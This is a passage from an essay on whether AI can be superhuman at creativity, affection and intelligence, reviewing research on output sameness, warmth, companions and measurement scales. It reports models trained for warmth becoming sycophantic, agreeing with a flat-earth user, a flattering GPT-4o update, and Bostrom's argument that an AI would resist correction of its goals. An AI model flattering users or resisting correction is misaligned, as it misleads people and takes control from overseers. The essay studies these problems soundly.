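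They then tried 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

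Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will score as similar even if their ideas are different. Among pairs with different ideas, between 20% and 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But nobody has collected comparable answers from people, and plenty of people would also say that time is like a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

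Even so, 80.5% of the answers about time from their 15 newer models included a river. A person who had to write 50 metaphors would remember the earlier ones and try something else, but a model normally starts afresh each time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied, perhaps for this reason.

Training can also make a model's answers more alike. Suppose readers give the river metaphor 8.1 out of 10 on average and the weaver metaphor 8.0. A model that maximises the rating of each answer will write about rivers every time, just as OpenAI's over-optimised model kept writing about weddings. Maximising the average rating also disadvantages work that divides people. If half of a poem's readers give it 10 and the other half give it 0, it averages 5 and ranks below a poem that everyone gives 6. Lehman suggests that science funders should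 sometimes back proposals that experts disagree about, because a proposal that everyone likes is unlikely to lead anywhere unexpected. A developer could train a model on the same principle, but would need a good measure of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better.

A more direct solution is to reward variety as well as quality. In 2025 John Joon Young Chung and colleagues trained language models on pairs of stories in which readers had preferred one to the other, and gave more weight to a preferred story if it was unlike others written for the same prompt. Their best model wrote stories about as varied as a collection written by people, and nearly as good as those of the leading models they tested. So training doesn't have to make models repetitive, but because this method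 compares a story only with others for the same prompt, it could reward a plot that is unusual in that group but a cliché elsewhere.

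## Affection: whether care can be optimised, or only its expression

A reader can enjoy a novel without knowing whether its author cared about her, so it makes sense to judge creativity by the work. Affection is harder to judge by what it produces. If a woman learns that her father's secretary wrote all the birthday letters he sent her, she will probably feel she has lost something, although the letters are as good as before. A developer who wants a superhumanly affectionate machine has to decide whether to optimise for expressions of love, like the letters, or for the love they seemed to express.

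### Four possible targets

"Affection" could mean at least four things that a developer might want more of:

- Reading feelings: working out that a teenager who says he is fine is actually upset.
- Expressing warmth: finding words that comfort him.
- Being motivated to help: acting for his good, even if he won't notice or be grateful.
- Feeling affection: being fond of him.

Care and its expression usually go together in people, but not always. A shy uncle may love his nephew and never manage to say anything comforting. Psychologists divide empathy in a similar way. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) distinguish understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and a concern that includes wanting to reduce the person's suffering.

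A developer can test how well a system recognises feelings if someone can supply the right answers, and she can score warmth by asking people how a reply makes them feel. She can't observe motivation directly, but she can look for it when the system would have to give up something, such as a good rating, to help someone. As with happiness, there is no agreed way to observe affection in a machine. A chatbot learns to write from people's novels and letters, so it could probably say "I love you" whether or not it felt anything. Belyaev's team had a similar problem with their tame foxes, since they could score how a cub behaved but not how fond of them it was.

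### Tests of emotional understanding

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six language models averaged 81% on five such tests, while the people in the original studies of the tests had averaged 56%. Some questions asked what a character was feeling, and others asked for the best way to deal with the feeling. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

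The models may have seen some of the questions before, because the lists are online. But when Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions, people found the new tests about as difficult as the originals. A model that had only memorised answers would struggle to write such tests.

The result is still some way from superhuman understanding. The people tested were mostly students and paid online workers, and the comparison was with their average score rather than the best one. Experts or theories of emotion determine which answers are correct, so the tests can't measure anything beyond the knowledge of the people who wrote them. The questions are also about how people typically feel, so they don't test what a close friend might know, such as whether Alfonso was in love with the supervisor.

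A better training signal would come from the person whose feelings the system is trying to predict. The system could predict what she will later say she felt, and be rewarded when it is right. Friends and parents often guess wrong, so a system trained this way could plausibly surpass them. Its accuracy would then be limited by how well people know their own feelings.

### Blind ratings of warmth

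Language models have also done well at expressing warmth. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online participants in the first two experiments, and from five volunteers trained to answer calls to a Toronto crisis line in the other two. In all four, people preferred GPT-4's replies and rated them as more compassionate.

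The conditions favoured the machine, which weakens this as evidence of superhuman warmth. The crisis volunteers had trained to talk on the telephone, where they can hear someone crying and ask what happened, but here they had to write a single message. The judges weren't the people in distress. The length of the responses may also have affected the judgements. Both Ovsyannikova and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier study of answers to medical questions from an online forum, in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of 585 cases, but the chatbot's answers were significantly longer.

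People tend to rate a reply lower when they think a machine wrote it. In one experiment that Wenger and colleagues describe, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers randomly labelled some as human, and people found those more empathetic. In another, people described a problem of their own. They felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones when they weren't told the source, but equally heard by both when the researchers labelled the replies honestly.

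In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, judges still rated AI replies higher than human ones when the replies were correctly labelled. This may be because the judges were reading replies to somebody else. A person in trouble herself has more reason to care who is answering.

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between human and AI replies. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then picked a reply from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they described their own experiences. People chose human replies more often, but they rated the AI replies more highly when they chose them and thought more effort had gone into them. The comparison of ratings is not entirely fair, because people rated only the replies they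 had chosen, and those who often chose the AI may have liked AI more to begin with.

The effect of the label has two plausible explanations. People may be prejudiced against machines, in which case the effect should fade as they get used to chatbots. Or they may want something that words can't provide, such as knowing that another person has thought about them. If so, better wording won't close the gap. A developer who optimised for ratings might still close it by making her chatbot pretend to be human.

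### Warmer and less accurate

A machine that expresses more warmth may become less helpful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to real users in a warmer style while keeping their meaning, then trained five language models to imitate the results. In one example, a user says that he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, but the warm one sympathises and agrees.

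They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how much the error rate rose after warmth training:

| What the user's message contained | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
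| The question and a wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |

The warm models were least reliable when the user was sad or mistaken, which is when a good friend's honesty would matter most. The paper's summary gives rises in error rate of 10 to 30 points, but the average rises were typically smaller.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked that warmth, rather than training in general, was responsible. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model. Warmth training apparently left the models' knowledge intact but made them less likely to contradict people.

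The experiment doesn't prove that warmth has to reduce accuracy. The models learned from replies that another model had rewritten, and those replies may have resembled a kind of human writing in which people avoid disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples from skilled therapists, who can disagree kindly. But the experiment does show that a score for warm language is a poor measure of the motivation to help, because somebody who wanted a sad person to get well would not give him worse medical advice for being sad.

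OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them and praised almost anything they proposed, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. Some testers had noticed that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial had liked it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since users enjoyed individual flattering replies but didn't want a model that flattered them all the time.

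### AI companions and loneliness

Between May and August 2026, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that in the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend. The figure was 50% among those who used AI every day. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that users in most countries were more likely to rate the quality of the relationship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australian users rated it high, compared with 12% of the Polish users.

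After Gallup adjusted for other factors, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than other young people. Odds are the ratio of people who are very lonely to those who aren't, so if 25% of the other young people were very lonely, for instance, about 36% of those who used AI as a companion would be.

This is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. Gallup's researchers say their data can't separate these explanations. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) also points out that Gallup didn't select people at random in 14 of the 16 countries, so the percentages may not hold for young people in general. An experiment that gave an AI companion to a random half of its volunteers would be better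 evidence of cause and effect.

The survey does suggest that users' ratings would be a risky objective for a companion. Young people who scrolled through short videos when they were lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. But high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of in-person friendships rose, while it stayed at about 33% whatever the quality of online-only friendships. These are correlations too, but they fit the view that what relieves loneliness briefly may not prevent it in the long term. Training a companion to provide short-term relief would do little to make it encourage its user to meet people in person.

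### Love as a practical skill

Joel Lehman, who helped to invent novelty search, proposes a better objective in *Machine Love* (2023). He suggests that machines could treat love as the skill of helping people grow in the way they want to. A machine could have this skill without feeling anything, and he would rather it didn't pretend to feel. He would also prefer a system that helped lonely people find each other to one that kept them company itself.

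Lehman first uses a simulation to show what is wrong with optimising for engagement, the time people spend using a product. A simulated person wanders a grid, looking for squares that satisfy five needs in order: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and fulfilling her potential. Satisfaction wears off, so she has to keep returning. Each square has a salience (how attractive it looks) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it satisfies the need).

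Lehman then let a program redesign the squares for belonging. When he rewarded it for meeting the person's needs, it made squares that were attractive and satisfied her quickly. When he rewarded engagement instead, her needs were better met at first as engagement rose. Then the program filled the grid with squares that looked very attractive but satisfied her slowly. She spent so long seeking belonging that she rarely moved on to esteem. Lehman built these possibilities into the simulation, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that real products work this way.

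In the simulation, the program can look up how well the person is doing. To replace this information, Lehman turned to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who described love as a combination of care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. He tested each with a language model from 2022:

- Care: the model read a log of the person's activities and judged whether she was flourishing. It correctly said no when she was spending 280 minutes at a time on social media between meals and work. Using its judgements as the objective led to better grids than the ones Lehman had designed by hand.
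- Responsibility and respect: some simulated people got a lot out of social media, for example because they had found a community of artists. The model wrongly judged from their logs that they were doing badly. Once it could ask them how they felt, it could reliably distinguish them from people who felt addicted.
- Knowledge: the model read diary entries about a relationship and tried to identify each partner's attitude to intimacy. It did this well for some couples, and detected contempt 99.6% of the time. But it often missed an insecure partner if the other was secure.

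These experiments had no human users. A language model wrote the simulated users' answers and diaries, and another copy of it interpreted them, so the model may only have been recognising its own stereotypes. Real people leave things out of their diaries and say they are fine when they aren't.

The proposal still improves on optimising for engagement, because it aims at the user's good and lets her correct how the system defines that good. Lehman accepts that there is no agreed measure of flourishing, and that a system maximising such a measure might manipulate people or overrule them for their own good. He hopes that several principles will be harder to exploit than a single number, but doesn't expect them to solve the problem completely. He would have developers optimise for something close to the motivation to help, and leave affectionate feelings to people.

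### Telling a machine to love us

A very powerful machine told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in people's brains to keep them in a permanent stupor. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing suggests telling it to love humanity instead. As the machine became more intelligent, it would better understand what love requires.

Prinzing has in mind the love between close friends and the compassion people feel for someone in distress, not romantic love or attachment to a particular individual. He cites research in which people thought it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but doesn't care about that person's well-being for its own sake. A machine that loved people in this sense would not want to put electrodes in their brains.

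It would also have to love everyone equally, so that it wouldn't help one person hurt another. If your friend Abe is furious with your friend Bea and wants to see her destitute, you won't help him, because you love Bea too.

Prinzing assumes that developers have already solved the hardest part, which is finding a way to give a machine a concept like love. The objective, like a reward for copying an ideally kind person, is easy to state, but nobody knows how to calculate it. Wanting to be loving also differs from loving someone. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who is delighted by a friend's visit until he discovers that the friend came out of duty. A machine that visited the patient because its goal was to be loving would have a similar problem, since it would be paying attention to him for the sake of its goal.

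Prinzing could reply that a machine intelligent enough to understand love would notice this and learn to care about people directly. He gives a similar answer to the worry that someone who loves us may be wrong about what is good for us, like a religious zealot who converts people by force. He expects a superintelligence to understand well-being better than we do. That is plausible if we can discover what well-being is through research, but less so if it depends on values that well-informed people disagree about.

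In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In his view, a machine that cared about people as a mother cares about her baby would not want to lose that instinct, because it wouldn't want them to die. Hinton admitted he didn't know how to build one.

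Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother offers only limited reassurance, because a crying baby can get her mother out of bed but can't stop her from choosing the baby's food, bedtime and vaccinations. Mothers also expect their children to grow up and take over these decisions, whereas Hinton's machines would stay more intelligent than people indefinitely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with him at the time, saying developers should aim for AI that preserves people's dignity and their control over their own lives.

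### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), suggests that developers cannot expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become loving by itself. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine could have the final goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and would understand human love only as a fact that might help or hinder production.

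Some philosophers object that a fully rational being who understood what suffering is like would want to relieve it. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Even if the philosophers are right, a machine could be dangerously good at planning without being rational in their richer sense.

The thesis is compatible with Hinton's and Prinzing's proposals, because if any goal can go with high intelligence, so can the goal of looking after people. But it does rule out relying on intelligence to supply that goal. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of people caring for one another, so training may produce something like care more easily than an obsession with paper clips. But human writing is also full of cruelty and manipulation,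 and a model can learn to write about care, cruelty or manipulation without adopting any of them as a goal.

Bostrom also argues that most final goals give an agent a reason to stop anyone from changing them, since the agent is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. This argument supports Hinton's claim that a caring machine would want to stay caring. But a machine that had learned a slightly wrong version of care, such as keeping people safe at the expense of their freedom, would resist correction for the same reason.

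### Is love something there can be more of?

These proposals treat love as concern for someone's well-being. Philosophers disagree about whether that is what love is.

Harry Frankfurt's account in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) is the closest to this view. He holds that love is mainly a concern for the beloved's good for its own sake. This concern comes in degrees, since one person may be willing to give up more than another for somebody's sake, so it is at least the kind of thing that optimisation could increase. Frankfurt also thinks that people can't simply choose whom to love, but this doesn't rule out optimisation, because a developer would shape the machine's concerns much as evolution shaped those of parents.

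But Frankfurt adds that love is for a particular individual whom nobody else can replace. A father who loves his son would not swap him for a similar boy with better manners. Prinzing cites Frankfurt in support of his proposal but excludes attachment to particular individuals, so the machine he describes would have only part of what Frankfurt means by love.

J. David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), describes love as an awareness of another person's value that breaks down our emotional defences against them. He denies that love is essentially a desire to do anything, even to help, and points out that people can love a relative they can't stand to be with. If Velleman is right, Lehman and Prinzing are describing what love often leads to, and a machine could keep getting better at that without loving anyone.

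Velleman's view also makes it hard to say what superhuman love would be. Following Kant, he thinks a person's value can't be weighed against the value of something else, so a lover doesn't do better by assigning it a higher number. A person might love more fully by lowering her defences further, but a machine that can't suffer has no need for defences. Openness seems to mean little in a machine with nothing to lose, though one could argue that having no need for defences would make it perfectly open to everyone.

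Niko Kolodny gives shared history a larger role. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), he argues that love consists partly in valuing one's relationship with someone, and that the relationship is a reason for the love. This explains why a mother's love for her daughter doesn't transfer to a stranger who looks and behaves exactly like her. It may also explain why some users who had got used to talking to GPT-4o demanded it back when OpenAI replaced it with a more capable model in August 2025.

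On Kolodny's view, training could at most give a machine the tendency to value its relationships. The relationships themselves would take time. A developer can run a million games of Go in a few days, but she can't speed up the ten years a robot nanny spends with a child. It isn't clear that copying a nanny that has already spent those years with the child would solve the problem, because the copy would have the memories but would have done none of the things it remembered.

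A defender of optimisation can reply that none of this prevents a relationship from improving. Couples who have been married for 20 years can still become more attentive to each other, and few people would think this demeans the marriage. The important question is which improvements would count as more love.

### More people, steadier care and wiser care

A machine could care for more people than any person can. Supporters of this view can argue that loving more people doesn't mean loving each of them less. A mother doesn't love her first child half as much when the second is born, and if she tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, she can still love both equally. If only a lack of time and attention stops her from loving a thousand children equally, a machine without that limit could surpass her.

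The best reply is that love involves giving someone priority. If a father would save a stranger's daughter as readily as his own, we might admire his fairness, but his daughter could reasonably wonder whether he loved her. Equal concern for eight billion people seems closer to the impartiality expected of a very good public health service. A developer could try to avoid this by giving each person a copy of the machine devoted to them alone. But if two people needed the only available ambulance, their machines would compete for it, and if the developer programmed the machines to compromise, neither would put its own person first.

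Steadier care is easier to defend. Wenger and colleagues note that AI doesn't get worn out by other people's suffering, and is available to people who have nobody else. Most parents would like to be more patient than they are, so they already regard steadiness as an improvement in their own love. Steadiness can also be measured, for example by counting how often a carer snaps at a confused old man who keeps asking the same question.

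But people value care partly because of the effort it takes. An exhausted father who gets up at four in the morning shows his daughter how much she matters to him, and a machine that never tires can't show her that. This is a good reason to think that love involves more than steadiness, but a weak reason to prefer less steady care. The daughter wouldn't want her father to be more exhausted so that his help would mean more. A more practical worry is that the machine's steadiness depends on the company that runs it, which might change the model or go out of business. Human carers also leave and die, but usually not all at the same time.

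Finally, a machine's care could be wiser. People often harm those they love by mistake, as parents did when they put babies to sleep on their fronts. Prinzing notes that a father who wants his daughter to flourish sometimes has to step back and let her struggle. A machine that was equally concerned for her, but better at predicting when she needed help and when she would learn more without it, would do her more good.

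What is good for a person depends partly on what she decides to do with her life, and if a machine's choices were always better than hers, she might stop deciding. Defenders of the machine can answer that a wise carer would foresee this and hold back, which is what Fromm meant by respect. The best care would then sometimes mean doing nothing, which might look like neglect for years, so a developer who rewarded visible help would train the machine to interfere.

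## Whether "beyond human" can be measured on a common scale

A machine could be more patient than any mother but worse at knowing when to leave a teenager alone. To say which is more loving, someone has to decide how much each quality counts. The same problem arises for any capacity with several parts, and some critics conclude that "beyond human" has no clear meaning even for intelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on what kind of measurement the claim needs.

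### What different scales allow

The usual classification of scales comes from a psychologist, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He asked how far people can change the numbers on a scale without spoiling it:

| Scale | Example | Harmless changes | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keep the order | Which has more |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | A new zero and a new unit | Also which differences are larger |
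| Ratio | Length | A new unit | Also how many times as much |

The hardness scale ranks minerals by which scratch which. Diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, but geologists could call diamond 50 without changing any fact about scratching. Celsius also measures differences, so the step from 10° to 20° is as big as the step from 20° to 30°. But 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A plank twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in metres.

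Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought psychologists were trying to make them more like interval scales. Averages can mislead on an ordinal scale. Suppose one pupil's essays get marks of 1 and 5, and another's get 3 and 4. The second pupil has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If the teacher relabels the top mark as 10, the essays stay in the same order, but the first pupil now has the higher average, 5.5 against 3.5.

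Stevens didn't want to ban such averages, because they often lead to useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who apply his categories today ignore long-standing criticisms of them. Their complaint is about choosing statistical methods and doesn't affect the difference between "more" and "twice as much".

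A system is superhuman at something if it ranks above the best human, so an ordinal scale is enough to establish this. Bolder claims require a stronger scale. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two differences requires an interval scale. He also describes machines that are each 10% more intelligent than the last, which requires a ratio scale and therefore a true zero of intelligence.

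### An IQ of 1,000

Psychologists originally calculated a child's IQ by dividing her mental age by her actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This doesn't work for adults, because a 40-year-old with an IQ of 150 would have to think like an average 60-year-old.

Modern IQ tests compare people with one another, fitting their scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 145 means doing better than all but about one person in 740. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived, and if they had all taken the test, the top IQ would be about 200. On the same curve, an IQ of 300 corresponds to one person in 10⁴⁰, and an IQ of 1,000 to one in 10⁷⁸⁴. A machine slightly cleverer than everyone who has ever lived would have the same rank as a vastly cleverer one, because both would come above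 everybody.

Contributors to the LessWrong forum thread *it’s not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* disagree about whether a better test could solve this. One points out that breeders can produce maize with more protein than any earlier plant, and that standard deviations still describe its protein content well. Another replies that protein is measured in grams, whereas an IQ test, like the hardness scale, can only rank a new result above or below earlier ones.

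Some parts of intelligence tests have their own units, such as the number of digits someone can repeat. But these can stop measuring intelligence when people push their scores high enough. If the standard deviation for digits is 1.5, the student who learned to repeat 79 digits instead of 7 ended up 48 standard deviations above average. That would give him an IQ of 820, though he could still repeat only about six letters.

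It is more promising to estimate people's ability from the difficulty of the problems they can solve, much as chess ratings are calculated from the strength of a player's opponents. Under the Elo system, a player who is 100 points ahead should score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will score 76% against C. Chains of such comparisons can extend ratings well beyond the best human, although errors build up with each link.

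Even this scale is compressed near the top. A good enough program can probably force a draw with White against perfect play. Since it has White in half its games, it would score at least 25%, which means a rating no more than about 190 points below the perfect player's. That limit comes from the rules of chess and is a poor measure of how much better the perfect player understands the game. But Elo gives "better than any human" a clear meaning, and rating differences predict who will win.

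### The case against a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly makes the broadest objection to a common scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He asks how anyone would rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, squirrels and blue whales by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are cleverer than people. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so he considers the idea of "smarter than humans" meaningless.

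He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything. This concerns what people can build rather than what they can measure, and one thing can still be better than another in every way that matters for a job, as a lorry is both faster and stronger than a donkey.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. They point out that there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and that people do badly in most of them. For example, we can't detect electric fields in water, and we echolocate much worse than dolphins. They call the human mixture of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability at some things and surprising mistakes at others.

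To give such a system an overall score, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, and say that another formula, about as plausible, will always give a very different answer. Here is an example with two abilities:

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 30% and 70% |
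|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 77.5 |

A beats B if mathematics and vision count equally, but loses if vision counts for 70%. They tie when mathematics counts for about 45%, and the scores don't determine whether it should count for more or less than that. C beats both A and B whenever both weights are positive.

### Being better at everything

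C dominates the other two systems, meaning that it is at least as good at everything and better at something. The computer scientist Ed Felten uses this idea to answer Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw and hit, and there is no obvious way to add these skills together. But every major-league centre fielder is better at the job than Felten, because each is better at every part of it. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has many dimensions.

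This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It needs only an ordinal scale for each test, with no shared unit, because C still leads on both if someone relabels the marks on either test without changing their order.

Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. Suppose a system has an independent 90% chance of surpassing the best human at each ability. Its chance of doing so at every ability is only 12% for a list of 20, and 0.5% for a list of 50. A commenter on Felten's post noted that we know which skills a centre fielder needs, but doubted that we understand intelligence equally well. However good current models are at proofs, they don't dominate people if the list includes reading neon signs.

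Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that odd failures like this prove little on their own. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, success at mathematics or on an IQ test proves little about a machine's other abilities.

People can sometimes agree on how to rank two systems even when neither dominates the other and they disagree about the exact weights. If everyone agrees that mathematics should count for at least half, they will all put A above B, even if some would give it 50% and others 90%. People can also compare one ability at a time, as Chalmers does with programming. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions. Comparing single abilities works well when people agree on what counts as doing better at them, but abilities like creativity and affection have parts of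 their own, which people would still have to weigh against each other.

### General intelligence in people and in models

Weights matter less when abilities are positively correlated. If people ranked in the same order for mathematics as for vision, any positive weights on the two abilities would preserve that order.

Something like this is partly true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.5, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Psychologists look for the single combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. They call it g, for general intelligence. If there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variation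 that this combination captures is:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45, the share is about 50%. This is typical of real tests, for which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a range of 40 to 60%. The paper also cites research in which different sets of tests gave values of g that correlated at more than 0.95. So for people, the choice of tests and weights is much less arbitrary than the example of A and B suggests. The measure is also useful because it predicts how well people do at school and work.

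Psychologists disagree about why g exists. Some think it reflects a feature of the brain that helps with all mental tasks, such as efficient neurons. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate even if no general ability exists. If each test draws on a large, random selection of small, unrelated skills, any two tests will share some of them. On either explanation, g summarises how people differ from each other, and it may not be able to rank a person against a machine.

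Researchers have found similar patterns in AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in 591 language models' scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 tests, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five tests. Krakauer's formula for the effective number of dimensions in a set of tests gives about 1.2 for his five.

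Models' abilities appear to correlate even more strongly than people's, but this is probably partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, taller ones tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, not because of a general factor underlying both.

Krakauer partly allows for this by grouping models by release date. On a set of four tests, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, released as companies began training models to reason at length. He suggests that skill at long searches for an answer was becoming less correlated with breadth of knowledge. That is plausible, but the last group contained only four models, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

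The result also depends on which tests researchers include. *Quantifying construct validity* describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found several factors instead of one. Most popular tests cover knowledge, mathematics and programming, so a factor common to all of them doesn't show whether a model can comfort a child. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence, since the models may just have learned a lot.

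### Scoring every environment

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without choosing a list of tests. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V

V is the reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in the environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 5-bit program has 1/32.

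A program's length depends on its language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, one testing mathematics and one testing vision, and that A and B get the same marks as before, divided by 100. If the mathematics program takes 3 bits and the vision program 5, A beats B by 0.125 to 0.095. In a language with built-in commands for handling pictures, the lengths might be reversed, and B would beat A by 0.100 to 0.078.

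Defenders can reply that changing the language changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. But a translator of only 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a suitable choice of language can bring the score of any agent that follows a computable rule close to the maximum.

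They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. So nobody can be smarter than everyone else in every possible respect, and Felten's reply to Kelly works only for a limited set of environments, which somebody has to choose. That isn't a serious problem in baseball, or for someone who cares mainly about the environments people live in.

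### Linking the benchmarks

Researchers can also put systems on one scale by combining the tests that already exist. The method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so they estimated each model's capability, C, and each benchmark's difficulty, D, from this equation:

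expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 88%.

The scores don't determine where zero is, because adding 10 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged. They don't determine the size of the unit either. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one particular reading test, much as Celsius sets it at the freezing point of water. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. The scale doesn't show that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4, because that ratio depends on where zero is set.

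They also used the index to predict how long a task can take a person before a model becomes unreliable at it. Their formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Because time has a true zero, we can say that GPT-5 can handle tasks about 48 times as long, although this doesn't make it 48 times as intelligent.

The index predicted these task lengths with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that a rough measure can be useful even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. Stevens held a similar view about averages.

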